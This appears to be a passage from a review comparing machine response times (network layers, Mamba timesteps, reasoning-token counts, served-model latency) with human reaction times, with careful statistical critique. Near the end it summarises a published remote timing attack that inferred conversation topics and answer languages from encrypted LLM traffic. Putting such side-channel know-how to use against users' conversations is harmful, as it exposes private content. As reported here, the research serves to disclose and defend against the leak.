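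Binning doesn't systematically change the slope, so 31 milliseconds a layer is still a fair summary of the average trend. But that figure is a poor guide to how well the solution layer predicts the time for any one trial. A partial correlation of .159 leaves more than 97 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained.

The researchers warn that the correspondence may arise because the same trials are hard for both people and the network, not because both use the same method. People took three to four seconds on average and could look back and forth between the pictures during that time, whereas the network makes a single pass without eye movements.

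### Layers in language models

Language models allow a similar comparison, because researchers can find the layer at which the right word overtakes a wrong one. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) did this with 18 language models and two vision models in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there.

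Many of their questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is the largest city and comes to mind more easily. The researchers measured the layer from which the right answer stayed ahead, and how strongly the model had favoured the wrong answer before that. This layer was generally later when there was a tempting wrong answer. Some medium-sized models favoured the wrong city in the middle layers and then switched to the right one. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, favoured the right city throughout.

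They then compared these measures with human data in five of their six domains, as they had none for the sixth, on gender stereotypes about professions. In one domain, 56 people typed the names of capitals while the program recorded every keystroke, including corrections. In another, people chose a category for an animal, such as mammal or fish for a whale, while the program tracked their mouse movements. In the other three, people chose between two possible capitals, judged logical arguments or recognised distorted pictures.

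This study used a stricter comparison than most. For each model, the researchers first predicted the human measure from the model's final output alone, including its uncertainty and the probability of the right answer. They then added one measure from the layers and tested whether the improvement in prediction justified the extra complexity. In many cases it did, although many of the layer measures accounted for almost none of the variance on their own. Larger models were not always better at predicting human times.

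The evidence is probably weaker than the statistics suggest. The regressions accounted for some people being slower than others, but not for some questions being slower for reasons the model measures don't capture. The typing experiment had only 42 questions. If one state's capital is hard to spell, all 56 people may be slow on it, and the regression counts this as 56 independent observations. A layer measure that happens to be high for that state will then appear to predict human times.

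An outsider could not use any of these layer measures, because computing them requires access to the model's internal activity and they do not affect its response time.

### Timesteps and reading times

Mamba, a type of language model that reads text one piece at a time, has an internal quantity called a timestep. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this timestep predicts how long people spend on each word.

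The timestep controls how much of its memory the model replaces at each word. In simplified form, a memory value h changes as follows:

new h = a^Δ × old h + Δ × (contribution of the new word)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed after training, and Δ is the timestep, which depends on the word. If a is 0.5, a timestep of 1 keeps half of the old value and a timestep of 3 keeps an eighth. The name "timestep" comes from the mathematics of continuous processes, in which a longer step allows more change. Mamba does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the timestep, so the timestep can't be detected by measuring how long the network takes to run.

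In the first set of human data, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. In the larger of two Mamba models, the timesteps of the best layer accounted for 22 per cent of the variance in reading times. The standard predictor is surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives a word based on the words before it. Surprisal from GPT-2, an older model, accounted for 21 per cent.

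The similarity between these two figures overstates how well the timestep performs against surprisal, because the 22 per cent comes from the best of 64 layers, chosen after the researchers had seen the results for all of them. Much of what the timestep predicts also overlaps with simpler measures. The length, frequency and position of the words, together with GPT-2's surprisal, already accounted for about 53 per cent of the variance. Adding the best layer's timesteps raised this to 54 per cent, a statistically significant but very small gain.

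Yamamoto and colleagues' second dataset recorded the eye movements of 180 people reading news-style articles. The best layers accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variance. In the smaller Mamba model, the two layers that had done best on the stories did not do especially well on the articles. The researchers speculate that readers who see one word at a time have to rely on memory, while those who see the whole text can look back. If so, the correspondence depends on how people read as well as on what they read.

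Graves noticed that his networks took extra steps at punctuation, where people also slow down. Many of Mamba's layers likewise have large timesteps at the start of a sentence. But the two layers of the smaller model that best predicted the story reading times respond weakly to sentence boundaries, so a shared slowdown at those boundaries cannot be the main reason they predict reading times.

### What a good test needs

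A useful test has to check predicted times for individual items, because many measures will put the averages of two conditions in the right order. Spieler and Balota (1997), in *Bringing Computational Models of Word Naming Down to the Item Level*, applied this standard to early networks that pronounced written words. They compared the networks' predictions for individual words with those of simple predictors, such as how common a word is, which a complicated network should at least be able to outperform.

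The test also needs a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any measure could be expected to reach. The average time for an image depends partly on who happened to take part, and no network can predict that part. To estimate the ceiling, an experimenter can split the participants into two random halves and correlate their average times across images. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all participants is

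R = 2r / (1 + r)

and the ceiling is √R. If the halves have a correlation of .60, R is .75 and the ceiling is .87. A network measure with a correlation of .30 then accounts for 12 per cent of the variance that it could have explained, which is .30² divided by .75. If the halves have a correlation of only .10, the ceiling is .43 and the same network accounts for about half of the explainable variance. A correlation of .30 is therefore weak in the first case and strong in the second.

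Subramanian and colleagues set a similar benchmark for their curves by checking how well the average person's curve fitted each individual's. The cascaded networks came close to this benchmark for overall accuracy but fell further short when the researchers compared object categories separately.

Random differences between training runs also add noise. Butkus and colleagues removed much of it by averaging over 100 networks. A single one of those networks would probably agree less well with people, and an outsider usually has only one network to test.

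Finally, the network's response time should predict variation in human reaction time that its confidence doesn't. In an early-exit network, the control can't be the confidence at every exit, because those values determine the response time at any given threshold. The confidence at the last exit is a fairer control because it shows how confident the network ends up, but not how soon it got there.

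An experimenter could run this test on an early-exit classifier with the existing human times for CIFAR-10. They would first predict the median human time for each image from the last exit's confidence and simple image properties such as contrast. They would then add the exit number at several thresholds and check whether the predictions improve for images not used for fitting. If they do, the way the network's confidence develops across its layers is related to human times.

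## Reasoning length and remote delay as response times of language models

Although most language models run all their layers for every token, their response times still vary with the number of tokens they write. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and each reasoning token normally takes one forward pass. If c is the time for one token and a is the time for everything before the first one, the response time is

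T = a + c × (R + A)

where R is the number of reasoning tokens and A is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a is half a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds and the answer is 10 tokens long. With 200 reasoning tokens the response takes 4.7 seconds, and with 1,000 it takes 20.7 seconds. That difference is 2,000 times the 8-millisecond gap between exits in the earlier examples.

Real models' response times fit this formula closely, although c increases as the text gets longer. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, and that switching on reasoning made some models take more than ten times as long.

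Some services hide a model's reasoning but report its length. OpenAI, for example, bills reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026). For an outside user, the token count is the nearest equivalent to the exit number of an early-exit network, because it doesn't depend on the hardware. However, it counts repeated passes through the same layers rather than the layers themselves. Counts from different models are not directly comparable, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one and models divide text into tokens differently.

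### Reasoning tokens and human reaction times

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) tested whether problems that take people longer also take a reasoning model more tokens. The study used seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgments of logical consistency, relational problems, intuitive judgments about short stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. It counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

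In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the number of reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 produced correlated with human reaction time, with an average correlation of .57 within tasks and a correlation of .97 across task averages. De Varda and colleagues found similar results with five other models.

The correlation of .97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points. Its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about .80 to almost 1. Arithmetic took both people and the model the least work and ARC puzzles the most, which many measures of difficulty would also predict. People's times on ARC also included the time they spent editing a grid by hand.

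The within-task correlations are more informative, but they vary widely. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the published data and found correlations of only .16 to .30 on the ARC puzzles for five reasoning models. The correlation was −.05 for DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning.

*Think Fast* (2026) reports another very close relation, but across models instead of problems. It estimates how hard a problem each model can solve without writing out its reasoning, measuring difficulty in both human solving time and reasoning tokens. The two estimates fit a line with an R² of .95, and a tenfold increase in human time corresponds to about 15 times as many tokens. Better models score higher on both scales, so a close relation was likely even if tokens poorly predicted how long humans take on any one problem.

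### One replication and one failure

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used a new task in which 120 people chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this task because the form of a question doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, by contrast, a model could learn that certain forms are hard and write more whenever one appears, even if it doesn't need the extra reasoning.

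People took longer on longer questions (r = .67), so Arthur controlled for question length. The remaining correlation between reasoning tokens and human time ranged from .23 to .55 across seven reasoning models. It was .20 for DeepSeek-V3, which was instructed to work step by step, and .33 for its reasoning counterpart, R1. This difference was not significant, so it doesn't establish that reasoning training produces the correlation. However, his figures match a test that treats the two correlations as coming from separate groups of people. A test that accounted for both correlations using the same human times would probably be more sensitive.

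One run gives only a rough measure of the reasoning length for a problem. When Arthur let GPT-OSS-20B choose its tokens with some randomness and averaged the reasoning length over 25 runs, the correlation with human response times rose from .41 to .55.

The same items were also hard for both people and models. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items that R1 answered correctly, and 47.8 per cent of the time, about chance, on items that it got wrong. Both people and models may simply take longer when two explanations seem equally good. Controlling for the model's confidence in its final answer would test this, as it would for an image classifier.

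In *Pseudowords as probes*, however, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relation between the number of reasoning tokens that R1 and o4-mini produced and how hard people found questions about invented words. Italian speakers chose, for instance, whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In a second experiment, participants matched an invented word to one of two real ones.

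This failure may be due more to the task than to the use of reasoning tokens as a measure of response time. In the first experiment, neither model agreed with people significantly more often than chance. People seem to rely on letter patterns that resemble parts of real words, whereas a language model receives the invented word in fragments that often break up those patterns. If a cue makes a choice easy for people but the model doesn't use it, there is no reason to expect the model to write less for that choice.

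### Problems, training and effort settings

On some tasks, the length of a model's reasoning clearly depends on the problem. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on problems that, according to a mathematical theory of language models, need more working as the input grows. When the model had to decide which of two values made up the majority of a list, the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the list's length, and accuracy was nearly perfect. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance. Similarly, in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on logic problems stayed almost perfect as the problems grew, while DeepSeek-V3's fell towards chance when it had to answer immediately.

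GPT-5.2 did not write more reasoning tokens for longer inputs on problems that the theory classes as easy, such as finding a maximum. A person would take longer to find the largest number in a longer list because they must read more numbers. The model can compare many numbers within one forward pass, so the count of reasoning tokens does not measure that work.

Training also affects the length of a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not directly penalize long reasoning. A developer can add a penalty for length, much as Graves penalized his networks for extra steps. Hu and other colleagues studied distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's written reasoning. Hu and Wang report that the imitators also wrote at length, but the length of their reasoning had an average correlation of .34 with human response times, compared with .64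 for the models they had learned from.

Customers can also use an effort setting to choose how much reasoning the model does. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when the wording of the task included a nudge towards one option. An outside user who compares two sets of questions therefore has to keep the effort setting constant and check that the questions don't differ in details of wording such as nudges.

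### Does the length do any work?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that de Varda and colleagues assume a causal link they have not tested. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long reasoning for trivial sums such as 2 + 2. They suggest that the length may be a pattern learned in training rather than a response to what each problem requires.

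Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-120B and its smaller version at three effort settings. The correlations with human times hardly changed, which they interpret as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens either, and on arithmetic the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say that stable correlations would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. This also weakens Vankov and colleagues' argument, because tokens the model never wrote could not have improved its accuracy.

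Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of token counts and times, so even a large change in length might not affect the correlation. If high effort multiplied the length of every answer by ten, the logarithm of each token count would increase by the same amount and the correlation would stay the same.

Their arithmetic results are better evidence. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder versions of sums, the models wrote more for the harder version. These were really 16 comparisons, each repeated at three settings that made little difference. Sums with more numbers or more digits also take more tokens just to copy out. Carrying avoids that problem, since 27 + 15 is as long as 22 + 15 but requires a carry. People were reliably slower on carries when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern, which a general habit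 of verbosity would not produce.

Another critic, Dujmović, compares birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues reply that they defend the correspondence only as a regularity in behaviour and don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm. This is reasonable, but it means they give up inferring the particular steps a model used from the length of its reasoning.

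### Long working and wrong answers

A long response may mean that the model is failing. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, partly because people who gave up early made few edits to the grid. The reasoning models' failed attempts lasted longer than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

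The published data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the analysis compares different models on the same puzzle, not one model's successful and failed attempts at it. The pattern was less clear on a set of relational problems, because each model made only five to eight errors. On these problems, the result for models reversed depending on whether Wang analysed them separately or together with people.

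On ARC, failed reasoning also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful reasoning of the same length. On the relational problems, it was more repetitive. An outsider who saw only the token count could not tell this repetition from progress.

Response times measured in seconds fit the same pattern. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed several services on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. The reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 seconds when it was wrong. GPT-4o, which produces no hidden reasoning, took 0.2 seconds in both cases. A mixture of easy and hard questions could explain o3's slower errors, as it could for people's.

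Comparisons between models are even less reliable. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved the most puzzles at every level of difficulty with the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most tokens without doing better. Each model generally used more tokens on harder puzzles, but the token count was a poor measure of how well organised the reasoning was.

### After the answer has settled

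The number of reasoning tokens measures fairly directly how much a given model computed. An outsider can't easily learn this about an early-exit network. The token count does not show how much of that computation was necessary to reach the answer.

Wang and Reid (2026) sampled several reasoning traces for the same question from each of 25 models, then paired a shorter trace with a longer one that followed the same plan. For every reasoning model that was not trained to imitate another model, the longer traces were essentially as accurate as the shorter ones. This is consistent with the finding that failed attempts are longer, because pairing by plan excludes many of the false starts and changes of approach that can lengthen a failed attempt.

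*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) went further and made a model skip its working. On a set of formal mathematical proofs, the model solved 34.8 per cent of the problems in one attempt with full working. When it skipped the working and made several attempts at each problem, at least one attempt succeeded on 36.4 per cent, and all the attempts together used about a quarter as many tokens. The comparison favours the short answers because an automatic checker could pick out the attempt that worked. Still, many of these problems evidently did not require all the working the model normally wrote.

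To find out when an answer settled, an experimenter can cut off the model's reasoning at several points and ask for an immediate answer. Suppose the full reasoning is 1,000 tokens long and the answers after 100, 300, 500 and 700 tokens are 12, 15, 15 and 15. If the final answer is also 15, it had settled by token 300. This is the same idea as prediction depth, measured in tokens instead of layers.

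*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used partial working in this way. It attributes the improvement in answers mainly to relevant content, not to the length of the text or a general style of reasoning. Stronger models could often recover from an incorrect start if allowed to continue, but they tended to repeat the error when they had to answer at once. A wrong start can therefore make the working longer without making the problem harder.

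Models often keep checking or repeating an answer after they first reach it, so their response times can overstate how long they needed to reach it. Some developers now train models with a penalty on every token after the first correct answer to reduce this.

Length is even weaker evidence about features. A question might take 600 tokens because it contains a long multiplication, because a word in it is ambiguous, or because the model checked an easy result three times. Reading the working may help, but it isn't a reliable record of the computation. MIT News quotes de Varda as saying that it often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct. A safer method is to change one feature of the question, such as the ambiguous word, and measure how the token count changes over many questions. Even then, the feature may have affected how much the model wrote but not its answer.

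### What a stopwatch adds on a served model

An outside user who has no token count must time the service, and much of the measured time is unrelated to the model's computation. A request may wait in a queue before the model starts on it. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a two-second wait adds as much time as 100 reasoning tokens. Batching also adds delays, as it does for image classifiers.

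Repeating a question to average out these delays can distort the measured times, because many services store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. The first run then includes the time to process the whole prompt, while later runs include much less processing time. If one set of questions shares a long introduction and the other doesn't, responses to the first set could be faster for this reason alone.

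A service may also send different questions to different models. *Exstill* describes how GPT-5 routes each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. If a small change in wording moves a question from the fast model to the slower one, the response may take several seconds longer. The delay would show how the router classified the question, but not that the new wording was harder for either model.

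Two models can rank in opposite orders by response time and by token count. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated more reasoning tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro but took 56 seconds per video, compared with Pro's 61.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding breaks the rule that each token takes one forward pass of the large model. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, describe the procedure:

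1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them in a single forward pass.
3. The service keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and discards the rest.
4. The small model drafts again from that point.

This saves time because a model can check several tokens at once much faster than it can write them one by one. In the usual version, the large model also supplies one token of its own at each check. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has a chance p of being accepted, the average number of tokens per round is

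1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

Each round produces an average of 4.1 tokens for predictable text (p = 0.9) and 1.9 for less predictable text (p = 0.5). If a round takes 60 milliseconds, 100 tokens take about 1.5 seconds for the predictable text and 3.1 seconds for the less predictable text.

The large model might have written the same text on its own, at the same speed in both cases. The difference in time depends on how well the small model predicts the large one's output. A slow response may therefore mean that the question was hard for the small model, which the user may not know exists.

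Carlini and Nasr looked for such differences in OpenAI's GPT-4 by timing the first 100 tokens of each answer, so the total length didn't matter. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The version from June 2023 was equally fast on both. A later preview was 10 per cent faster on the easy requests, and the version from April 2024 was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using. The experiment also doesn't separate difficulty from predictability, because the easy requests were highly predictable.

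They also tested what someone who could observe only encrypted traffic might learn. On openly available systems they ran themselves, they used timing to distinguish medical conversations from programming ones, and after several exchanges they were right between 89.5 and 99.8 per cent of the time. On the ChatGPT website, they used the sizes of the data packets as well as their timing. They identified the topic of a single message about 80 per cent of the time, and the language of the answer, out of ten possible languages, about half the time.

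These figures describe services as they were in 2024, and timing patterns can change within weeks. Carlini and Nasr trained their method on one day and tested it over the following month. It remained accurate on two of Anthropic's Claude models. It gradually became less accurate on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, its accuracy suddenly dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

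### Comparing the three measures

An outside user can often record three things about a response:

| Measure | What it includes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | everything from sending the question to receiving the last token | queues, server load, length of the answer, speculative decoding |
| Time to first token | network delay, queue and reading of the prompt, plus all the working if the service hides it | stored prompts, server load |
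| Reported token count | the tokens that the model generated, including hidden working if the service counts it | effort setting, verbosity, routing to another model |

The token count is the best of the three measures for studying reasoning length. The user should take the same precautions as with an image classifier, and should also fix the effort setting and the model version and ask for answers of the same length.

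Elapsed time is a useful check on the token count. Suppose the responses to two sets of questions both average 500 tokens, but one set takes 10 seconds and the other 6, with equal times to the first token. Longer reasoning can't explain the difference, because the token counts are the same. More likely causes are server load, a router that sent some questions to a different model, or a small model that drafted one set of answers more successfully.
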